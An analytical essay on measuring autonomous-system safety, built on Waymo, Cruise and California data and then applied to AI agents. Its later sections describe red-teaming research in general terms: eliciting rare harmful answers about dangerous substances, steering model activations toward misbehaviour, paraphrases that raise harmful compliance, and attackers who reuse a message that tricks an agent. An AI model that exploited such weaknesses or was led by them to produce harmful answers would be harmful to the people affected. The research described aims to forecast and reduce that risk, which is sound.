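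A company could improve its disengagement figures by choosing easy roads. In Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith describes how a company could drive many easy freeway miles in California and do its real testing in another state. Vogt complained that the metric was already pushing companies towards easier places. This matters especially for restricted autonomy, because a developer can improve its record by narrowing the conditions in which it collects the data.

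### Cruise's good figure and what followed

Cruise reported 27 disengagements in 770,049 miles for 2020, or one every 28,520 miles. It said it had driven more than 60,000 miles per disengagement in the second half of the year and had none in the last three months. Three years later it lost its permits to operate without a driver, after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian and the DMV concluded that the company had misrepresented the crash.

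Waymo's disengagement rate for 2020 was within 5% of Cruise's, so the rates did not predict that only Waymo would keep its permits.

This is only one pair of companies, and Cruise's software and area of operation had changed a great deal by 2023. But there is also reason to expect a weak link, because disengagement counts come mostly from cars with a safety driver, who deals with a problem before it has consequences. In August 2023, Cruise's driverless taxis froze at intersections and blocked emergency responders, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A safety driver can move a frozen car within seconds, but an empty car can block a street until somebody comes to fetch it.

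Pony.ai, another robotaxi developer, had a similar experience on a smaller scale. It reported one disengagement every 10,738 miles for 2020. In October 2021, small rounding errors caused the software in one of its driverless test cars to misjudge whether its location data matched, and the automated driving system shut down. The car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds. *Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) found that safety drivers in California's early tests took an average of 0.83 seconds to take control. A driver in the Pony.ai car might therefore have prevented the crash, and the company would have listed the fault in its annual report as one more disengagement.

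The count also leaves out severity, one of the three factors in expected harm. A takeover that prevents a fatal collision could count the same as one that prevents a missed turn.

### Cars in commercial service

Companies had to report disengagements only from testing, not from driving under a deployment permit, which allows a company to run a commercial service. The reports therefore covered a smaller share of a company's driving as its commercial service grew. According to the Assembly's briefing, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. Waymo's disengagement report for 2025 covers 3.3 million miles of testing.

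Test miles are also an unrepresentative sample of a mature company's driving. Waymo said its 2020 tests spanned different vehicles, software and environments, and that the rate in any one year could not predict real-world performance. If a company keeps testing new vehicles or new kinds of road while its established service runs under another permit, its disengagement rate in testing may worsen for years without the service becoming any less safe. This may have happened to Waymo after 2020, though the totals alone aren't enough to confirm it.

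A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have made companies report disengagements during both testing and deployment. This would have closed the gap in reporting, but the deployment reports would have been less informative than they seem. The most common kind of disengagement can't occur in a taxi with no driver, because nobody is in a position to take over, so a deployed fleet needs a different measure.

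### What the reports are good for

The reports had defenders, mainly because there was nothing better. Claims Journal (2020) called them a selective snapshot but also the only standardised measure of the technology available to the US public. Even a company that wanted to hide poor performance had to report its numbers in writing and give a cause for each disengagement.

The data is probably most useful for following one company over time. Waymo averaged 11,017 miles per disengagement in 2018, 13,219 in 2019 and 29,945 in 2020, its sixth straight year of improvement. If its definitions and test conditions stayed much the same, this is reasonable evidence that the cars were getting better. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also cautions that the disengagement rate can fall because safety drivers come to trust the car more, even if the system hasn't changed.

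Earlier studies reviewed in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found that disengagements initiated by the car became rarer as companies gained experience, while the rate of those initiated by drivers stayed high. The paper attributes the high rate to a lack of trust in the technology. Drivers may also have been right to step in, but knowing whether they were would require evidence of what the car would have done next.

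The reported causes of disengagements are useful to engineers. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* cites a study by Lv and colleagues that found software problems to be the most common cause. But the companies described the causes in their own words, so researchers have had to do considerable work to make the descriptions comparable. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, checked and converted the records for 2014 to 2019 by hand. Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, used a language-processing model to sort the reports up to 2020 into causes and effects.

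Peer-reviewed work has found much less evidence linking disengagements to crashes. Dixit and colleagues found that accidents closely tracked autonomous miles, as expected if cars crash at a fairly steady rate. Estimates of disengagements per crash vary widely. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) cites a figure of one accident per 178 disengagements. Boggs and colleagues, whose work the *Mixed-Effects Model* article also reviews, examined 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, or about one crash per 1,290 disengagements. Reporting habits could explain most of this sevenfold gap, since Apple's 76,557 events from before July 2018 equal almost half of the disengagements in the Boggs study.

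*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* attributed none of the 41 pre-crash disengagements it examined to a fault in the car's perception, hardware or software. Safety drivers probably caught such faults in time, though the faults may also be harmless. If drivers did catch them, crashes in supervised testing are weak evidence of what the same faults would do in a car without a safety driver.

### The reporting rules of April 2026

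On April 28, 2026, California replaced disengagement reports with several narrower measures. The state's DMV said it made the change because disengagements "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had lobbied for the change, arguing that the old requirement led them to report routine events that had no bearing on safety. The DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out which permit holders must report what.

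| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, where a person in the car takes over |
| Immobilizations | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles travelled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Collisions | Within 5 days, then monthly | Within 5 days, then monthly | Within 5 days, then monthly |

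Companies have had to report collisions since April 28. Monthly reporting of the other measures began on August 26, and the first quarterly reports were due by September 30. Since July 1, police have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law, and the company must normally send it to the DMV within 72 hours.

A *system failure* is a malfunction that stops the automated driving system from reliably doing its part of the driving. In testing, it counts only if the safety driver takes over in response. An *immobilization* occurs when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. The company must state how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked emergency vehicles. *Hard braking* means slowing by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with a deceleration above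 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. It counts only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

The new reporting requirements do the most to fix the gap in commercial service. Deployed fleets must now report immobilizations, collisions and miles, so the public record should grow as a company expands. Previously, the DMV learned of stuck cars only from social media and the news, according to the Assembly's briefing.

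Companies also have less room to decide what counts. A car's logs can show whether it braked harder than a fixed threshold, and two companies should get the same answer from the same data. But someone still has to decide whether a takeover followed a malfunction. Suppose a car in working order misjudges a gap in traffic, and the safety driver brakes to prevent a collision. The company might argue that the system had not malfunctioned and leave the event out. The old definition would have covered it, because safety required the driver to take over. The new rules may therefore exclude some near misses as well as takeovers made as a courtesy.

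Differences between easy and hard test conditions remain a problem, at least in part. Companies must give the location of each hard-braking event, but the DMV's memo lists no requirement to break down miles by road type or weather. Without that breakdown, nobody could tell from public data whether a company in Nuro's position had moved to harder roads. The 35 mph threshold also excludes streets like the 25 mph one where Cruise's taxi dragged the pedestrian.

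Companies have been filing the new measures for only a few months, so it is not yet known whether they predict later safety any better. Immobilization reports at least directly record the kind of trouble Cruise's fleet was causing in the summer of 2023. Seeing immobilizations accumulate month by month would have given a regulator better grounds for acting than a disengagement rate from 2020.

### Interruptions of AI agents

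AI agents have no equivalent of California's reports. The nearest counterpart to a disengagement is an interruption, in which the user stops an agent partway through a task. Software can count interruptions automatically, and Anthropic has published figures on how often users interrupt Claude Code. But as a measure of safety, interruptions have much the same weaknesses as disengagements, and some of those weaknesses are more severe.

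A user may stop a coding agent because it is about to delete the wrong file, or because the user has just thought of a better approach. The two look the same in a log, so telling them apart requires asking the user. Users will also probably stop an agent more often when they start giving it long and difficult jobs, even if it has become more capable, just as harder roads could have lowered Nuro's figure.

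A low interruption rate is weaker evidence of safety than a low disengagement rate. Test drivers are trained and paid to watch the road, but an agent's user may be reading email in another window. Even an attentive user may have no time to react if a single command deletes a database. When users let an agent run unattended, interruptions fall to zero because nobody is there to interrupt, so the rate provides no evidence about safety when the agent has the most autonomy.

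One partial remedy, suggested by California's new rules, is to count events that don't depend on someone watching. For an agent, these might include commands the sandbox refused, changes users later reversed, and data they had to restore from a backup. A developer would need to divide each count by the number of tasks of the same kind, or a shift towards easier work would make the results look better. The counts would still miss any damage nobody has noticed yet.

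## How much safe operation proves that a failure is rare

Once a company runs cars without safety drivers, it can measure crashes per mile directly instead of inferring safety from disengagements. But the worst crashes are rare. Roughly one person dies on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a fleet with ten times that death rate would still have about a 90% chance of driving its first million miles without a death.

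### The rule of three

Suppose that crashes happen independently and at a steady rate of λ per mile. The number of crashes in *n* miles then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* crashes is

P(*k*) = e^(−λ*n*) (λ*n*)^*k* / *k*!

For *k* = 0 this reduces to e^(−λ*n*). A fleet with no crashes could still have a rate above zero, so the useful quantity is the highest rate that the clean record leaves plausible. By convention, this is the rate at which a record so clean would occur only 5% of the time:

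e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a fleet drives 3 million miles without an injury, its injury rate is, with 95% confidence, at most one per million miles.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. They started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show a rate no higher than that, a fleet has to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the 3 in the formula to 4.74, and the requirement to about 435 million miles.

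Showing that cars are better than human drivers by some margin usually takes far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated both requirements for three kinds of harm:

| Harm | US rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no failures to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
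| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes that the cars really are 20% better, and gives the test an 80% chance of detecting it.

A developer that picks easier roads needs more miles to show that its cars are as safe as human drivers. If people die half as often per mile when humans drive on those roads, the cars have to go twice as far without a death.

Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the RAND analysis against a critic on a mailing list for safety engineers, who dismissed it as simplistic assumptions fed into basic formulas. Strigini replies that the analysis is ordinary statistical inference, which assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Developers update their software often, so the RAND figures, if anything, understate how much driving they need to show that failures are rare.

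### The older limit from aviation

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades earlier. A common requirement for aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This is less extreme than it looks, because 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

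Testing can't show that a system meets a requirement as strict as a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculate how long the tests would take in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system just met that requirement, testers running one copy continuously would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

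Long testing is still needed when faults are repaired as they appear. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later ones take longer to find, and removing them helps less. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the estimated average time between failures was 289 time units after 40 failures, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run of the software can give confidence that it hasn't.

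Driving is a less extreme case. Assuming an average speed of 25 mph, the US road death rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, some 270 times the airliner limit. Butler and Finelli also assumed that testers could rarely afford more than 10 copies of a system, whereas Waymo has thousands of cars, which earn fares while they collect evidence. A large fleet can therefore test claims about driving that a handful of prototypes could not, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

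### How a small deployment can justify a larger one

Developers usually respond by starting small and expanding if nothing goes wrong. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much expansion a clean record can support. They estimate the chance that the fleet will get through a limited amount of further driving without a mishap, rather than trying to prove a low failure rate once and for all.

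Their method is Bayesian, which means it assigns a probability before the evidence comes in and then updates it. The assessor supplies only *P*, the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault. Nobody can say with much authority how the remaining 1 − *P* is spread over possible failure rates, so the method is "conservative" and assumes whichever spread gives the worst forecast.

If a fleet has driven *T* miles without a mishap, the probability that it will drive another *kT* miles without one is at least the minimum, over all *x* between 0 and 1, of

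[*P* + (1 − *P*) *x*^(*k*+1)] / [*P* + (1 − *P*) *x*]

Here *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first *T* miles. For *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, the worst value of *x* is about 0.69, and the guaranteed probability is 0.94. A faulty system with this value of *x* would probably have survived the first *T* miles but would have only a 16% chance of surviving a stretch five times as long.

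Bishop and colleagues list the prior confidence that an assessor needs in order to be 95% sure of no mishap:

| Further driving, as a multiple of past driving | Prior probability of no dangerous fault |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 82% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 100 | 95% |

An assessor who starts at 92% can therefore allow five times as much driving as the fleet has already done, and the allowance grows with every mile driven without a failure. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles run for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months. That supports another 600 vehicle-months, which is ten years for the same five vehicles. If the operator then adds ten vehicles a month, that allowance lasts only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year extends this to about 15 months.

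The table also shows how much the forecast depends on the prior. An assessor can forecast 100 times as much driving with 95% confidence only if they were already about 95% confident before the trial began. An assessor who says 92% when 50% would have been realistic lets the fleet drive five times its past mileage instead of a fifth of it.

Bishop and colleagues think a high prior probability that the failure rate is zero is plausible for simple, well-checked vehicles in controlled places, such as a truck in an open mine or a driverless metro train. They don't expect such a high prior for cars that rely on machine learning in city traffic. For those cars, an assessor could instead use the probability that the failure rate is very low, but the simple calculation then holds only for short periods of operation. So the method favours restricted autonomy, but it suits systems like airport shuttles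 better than robotaxis.

The forecast also assumes that the vehicle stays the same and that past trips are a fair sample of future ones. Summer driving, for example, is not a fair sample of winter driving. A single mishap reduces *P* to zero, because a system without faults could not have caused it. Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for records with some failures, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) allows for new conditions if the assessor can state how confident they are that these are no more dangerous than the old ones.

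*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the abstract of a talk to safety engineers, rejects this approach for public roads. It argues that relying on mishap-free testing, or on a claim that the system is "probably perfect", exposes other road users to undue risk. It proposes basing expansion on the safety case instead. The objection seems right wherever the prior is little more than a guess. But a safety case is also the most obvious source of a better prior, so the two approaches may be closer than the abstract suggests.

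Even strong prior evidence removes only part of the required driving. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an assessor who is already 90% confident that a car is 100 times safer than the target for deaths still needs 69 million miles without a death, down from 275 million. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) suggests that such confidence could come from a separate safety system that doesn't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

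Another way to reduce the miles needed is to test the car's components separately. In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021) consider a simplified car on a straight, one-lane road where stationary objects sometimes block the way. If the car meets fewer than one object per 100 km and fails to brake for fewer than one in 1,000, it will have fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. By the rule of three, proving that collision rate directly would take 300,000 km without a collision, while proving the braking failure rate would take about 3,000 objects without a miss. Meeting that many objects on the road would also take about 300,000 km, so the saving comes from putting them in front of the car on a test track. The saving therefore depends on how closely the test objects resemble real ones.

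### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes, a 94.82% reduction, which implies about 58 expected crashes and about 3 actual ones. The crash counts implied by each city's percentage also add up to 3.

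| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The intervals come from the Poisson distribution. A count of 3 is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8, which is 1% to 15% of the human benchmark of 58. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the serious-injury result, even with so few crashes. However, the calculation treats the benchmark as exact, and it is much more open to dispute than Waymo's own count. The benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for chance to explain the apparent advantage in serious crashes.

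### How Waymo calculates the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers take police-reported crashes and total miles driven from state records for the counties where its cars operate. They keep only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They then count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A driverless fleet's crash rate is based on crashed vehicles, so comparing it with a human rate based on crashes would make the fleet look twice as bad as it is.

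Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive. The benchmark is

*B* = Σ *w*ⱼ *b*ⱼ

where *w*ⱼ is the share of Waymo's miles in a small area *j*, and *b*ⱼ is the human crash rate there. Suppose people have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does three-fifths of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 4.4. The adjustment is fair, since downtown streets are harder, but it can change the apparent result a good deal.

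Waymo raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for the 32% that, by a federal estimate, go unreported to police. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 instead of 1,024, and the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments because it has no suitable estimate, so those comparisons probably understate the reductions slightly.

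Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust its human benchmark for time of day because the state mileage figures are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that a Waymo car is safer than a sober person who is paying attention. Waymo answers that its cars replace the current mix of drivers, and that nobody records how many miles sober drivers cover.

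### Criticism and replies

Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports complaints that Waymo's cars drive only on mapped city roads, that there are too few severe crashes to learn much from, and that most of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo replies that peer-reviewed journals have published its methods and that anyone can recalculate the results from its public files, which draw on federally required crash reports. It also argues that a large difference can show up clearly in a small sample of crashes. The interval for serious injuries supports this argument.

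*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, is the best outside check so far. IIHS researchers removed duplicates and trivial events from crash reports for 2021 to 2024, then judged which of the remaining crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is very close to Waymo's own, although IIHS used a different method. But both analyses depend on mileage that Waymo supplies. Other companies don't volunteer theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

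Goodall, an outside researcher quoted in Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, says Waymo is the best of the companies at this kind of reporting. According to the article, the human baseline is the harder problem.

Waymo has good evidence that its cars don't do well just because they are new, or because they often drive empty and so have nobody inside to hurt. It cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent-model cars driven by people. It also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. However, the insurance study was a collaboration between Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re.

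The serious-injury figure has two weaknesses that are harder to dismiss. Waymo takes injury severity from the police report and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. If six of those unknown cases were serious-injury crashes, the reduction would fall from 95% to about 84%. The record also combines every software version since 2020, so an old version's good performance could hide a decline in a new one.

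The recent figures offer some reassurance that safety has not declined. Waymo's release through March 2026 already implied 3 serious crashes, so there seem to have been none in the next 50.7 million miles. The rule of three puts the rate for those three months at no more than 0.06 per million miles, less than a third of the overall benchmark of 0.21. This could change, because the newest crashes are also the most likely to be waiting for a police report.

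### Common, serious and fatal harms

For injury crashes, Waymo has established the second premise about as well as road data can, at least on surface streets in the cities where it operates. The number of events is large, an outside group found a similar result, and no plausible error in the benchmark is large enough to explain the difference. Minor scrapes are more common but harder to compare. Waymo (2025) stopped publishing a comparison for them after federal reporting rules changed, because no human data uses the same threshold.

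The evidence on serious injuries is also strong, but it rests on three crashes and could change if more police reports arrive. It excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven too little for a comparison. Higher speeds there could change the number and severity of crashes, by an amount that can't be estimated from the surface-street record.

Waymo's record doesn't yet prove that fatal crashes are rare. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles to test deaths separately, so it combines them with serious injuries. Its total of 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's example, but that example requires a record with no deaths and uses a national rate that includes freeways and rural roads. Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the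 other driver. These results are encouraging, but a simulation can include only the dangers its designers reproduced.

Waymo's effect on deaths may become clear sooner than the RAND figures imply. If its cars cause deaths at 80% below the national rate, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show it. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027. If the true reduction is only 20%, driving the 11 billion miles needed to show it would take more than 50 years at the same pace.

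None of this evidence existed when Waymo first removed its safety drivers. Waymo says it uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and treats the crash record as a check afterwards. A company starting now would also have to justify its first driverless miles without a crash record of its own.

### Why AI agents have no comparable record

Agents could build up a safety record much faster than cars. If an agent completed 3 million independent tasks without a serious failure, the rule of three would put its serious failure rate at no more than one in a million, with 95% confidence. A popular agent might complete that many tasks in days, but no public record for agents resembles Waymo's.

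People notice car crashes, but an agent's mistake may go undetected for months. If users discover only a fraction *d* of failures, a record of *n* tasks with no known failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 / (*dn*), rather than 3 / *n*. After 30,000 such tasks, the limit is one failure in 10,000 if users notice every failure, but one in 1,000 if they notice a tenth of them. Nobody can calculate the limit without checking a sample of finished work to estimate *d*.

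The public lacks the numbers to compare AI agents with people the way it can compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Waymo's crash rate is based on crash reports that a federal order requires and mileage that the company publishes voluntarily, and police records of human drivers' crashes provide the comparison. Agent developers don't have to report ordinary losses such as a deleted database, and they don't publish how many tasks of each kind their agents complete. There is also no standard count of how often human engineers delete the wrong database.

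Even with complete logs, the statistics would apply less well, because the Poisson calculation assumes that failures occur independently and at a steady rate. An attacker who finds a message that tricks an agent can send it thousands of times, so a clean record before then is weak evidence that the agent will be safe afterward. A company could still use the rule of three for a fixed agent that does one kind of task on trusted data, if it checked enough of the results.

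## How small risks add up across a fleet

Premise 3 is that a low failure rate stays acceptable when a whole fleet operates at it. A passenger and a regulator can disagree about whether a given rate is acceptable, because the passenger takes one trip while the regulator is responsible for all of them. The simplest case is a fleet whose failures are independent, meaning that one car crashing does not make another car more likely to crash.

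### From one trip to a year of trips

If each mile carries a chance *p* of a failure, then *n* miles produce *np* failures on average. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*)

When *np* is far below 1, the expected number of failures and the chance of at least one failure are almost equal. As *np* grows, they diverge, because a probability cannot exceed 100% while the expected number of failures keeps rising. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply. That averages one harmful reply a day, but the chance of at least one on any given day is 63%, because some days have several and others have none.

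Waymo has recorded about 3 serious-injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 0.011 per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21. Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. The trip lengths in the table are hypothetical.

| Exposure | Serious crashes expected, Waymo | Chance of at least one, Waymo | Serious crashes expected, human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
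| One 5-mile trip | 0.00000006 | 1 in 18 million | 0.000001 |
| Two such trips a day for a year | 0.00004 | 1 in 25,000 | 0.0008 |
| The fleet for a week | 0.04 | 4% | 0.9 |
| The fleet for a year | 2.3 | 90% | 44 |

The risk to a single rider is even lower than the table implies, because the count includes crashes that hurt only people outside the car. For the company, though, a serious crash in any given year is almost certain, and one crash is little evidence of whether the cars have become less safe. The yearly figure is also uncertain, since a record of 3 crashes is compatible with anything from one every two years to about seven a year.

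The chance of at least one crash is a poor standard for judging a large fleet because it approaches 100% for any fleet that drives enough, even one with excellent human drivers. It is the right measure only when a single crash would be unacceptable.

### Why the national figure is not a forecast

NHTSA reports 39,254 road deaths in the United States in 2024, a rate of 1.19 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. Over that distance, Waymo's rate would produce about 36,000 serious crashes a year, compared with about 700,000 at the human benchmark. A serious crash is one in which somebody is badly hurt or killed, and most are not fatal.

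Both results are simple multiplication, not predictions of what would happen if Waymo's cars did all the country's driving. The rates come from surface streets in five metropolitan areas and leave out freeways and remote rural roads. Waymo's rate is based on so few crashes that the national figure could be anywhere from about 7,500 to 107,000, even if driving nationwide were like driving in those five areas. The rates count crashed vehicles, so a collision between two Waymo cars would count twice.

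The traffic around the cars would also be different. Waymo reports that 88 of its 183 injury crashes were rear-end collisions. If a human was driving the rear vehicle in many of those, a country without human drivers would have fewer of them.

A 95% reduction can still leave a very large number of injuries. But a regulator who looked only at that number would have to ban human driving before banning the fleet. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. At that rate, driving 10,000 miles carries about a one in 10,000 chance of a death, a risk that millions of people take every year. Premise 3 therefore has to compare a fleet's total injuries with something, rather than require that the total be small, and people disagree about which comparison to use.

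### What NHTSA inferred from one report

A regulator can also use a fleet's mileage to infer from one known failure that similar ones have probably occurred. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a news report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists that single incident and no crashes or injuries. It notes that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week. Based on this mileage and its contact with Waymo, the agency concluded that "the likelihood of other prior similar incidents is high".

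Suppose the cars meet a school bus with its lights flashing once every 10,000 miles. In 100 million miles they meet 10,000 such buses. If the cars fail once in 10,000 encounters, the fleet should have had about one incident. If they fail once in 1,000, it should have had about ten. Most incidents never reach the news, because someone has to film them and share the video. If one in ten does, the chance of exactly one news report is 9% at the lower failure rate and 37% at the higher one. A single report is therefore about four times as likely if the failure recurs at the higher rate.

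This was enough to justify an investigation, and NHTSA used it only for that. It would have been weak support for a verdict because it includes neither a reliable count of the other incidents nor any data on how often human drivers pass stopped school buses.

### Errors over a long agent task

For an AI agent, risk accumulates within a single task as well as across tasks. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error and a job takes 200 actions, the chance of at least one error is

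1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

A person who gives the agent ten such jobs a day would see an error about every five days. A company whose customers run a million jobs would see errors in about 20,000 of them. To reduce that to one job in a million, each action would have to fail less than once in 200 million attempts.

Many errors do no lasting harm, because the agent notices a failed command and tries again. If it fixes 99 of every 100 errors, only about 200 of the million jobs end with an unfixed error. An agent's ability to recover from errors can therefore matter as much as its accuracy.

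Restricting the agent to shorter tasks helps less than it appears to. A 20-action task has a 0.2% chance of an error, but ten in a row bring the chance back to 2%. The gain comes from having a person or an automatic test check the result between tasks.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to test for

The calculations so far assume a known failure rate. A developer about to release a model has only its test results, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, propose a way to extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment.

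Their method starts from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that the model refuses once may still have a small chance of drawing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability. If the queries in a deployment have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and the model answers each one once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

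1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a separate *p* for each query. A few dangerous queries often contribute most of the risk, so the developer needs to know how bad the worst query in a large deployment will be.

To estimate that, the developer measures *p* for every test query, converts it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and takes the ten highest scores. These scores tend to fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are, and the developer extends that line to larger numbers of queries.

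This means that each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent of the worst query's probability of producing a harmful answer shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose that probability is typically 10⁻⁶ for the worst query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460, for the worst in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore find no harmful answers even though some query in deployment produces one fairly often.

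Jones and colleagues tried this on queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72%, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer were less accurate, missing by a factor of about 20 on average when they started from 1,000 queries.

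These results are impressive for such small tests, but the deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests, and both used the same kind of queries. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring every harmful answer would have taken too many resources.

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives rare harmful answers, using a tenth to a twentieth of the samples that plain repetition needs. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model would have been to give it. They also found that innocent rewording can greatly change the risk. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a paraphrase raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to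 19%. A developer who tested only the first wording would have badly underestimated the risk of the second.

The forecasts did less well in a later test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to toxic messages that real users had sent to chatbots, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One reason the method can fail is that a deployment contains rare kinds of input that the test lacks, and extrapolating from the other scores cannot reveal them. If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred.

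Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. On the toxic messages, this cut the squared error of the forecasts to about a third. They trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so it is unclear how well the training works on the models that companies deploy most widely.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more direct approach. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an old model, has the new model write the next reply in each, and counts the bad replies to forecast how often they will occur after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

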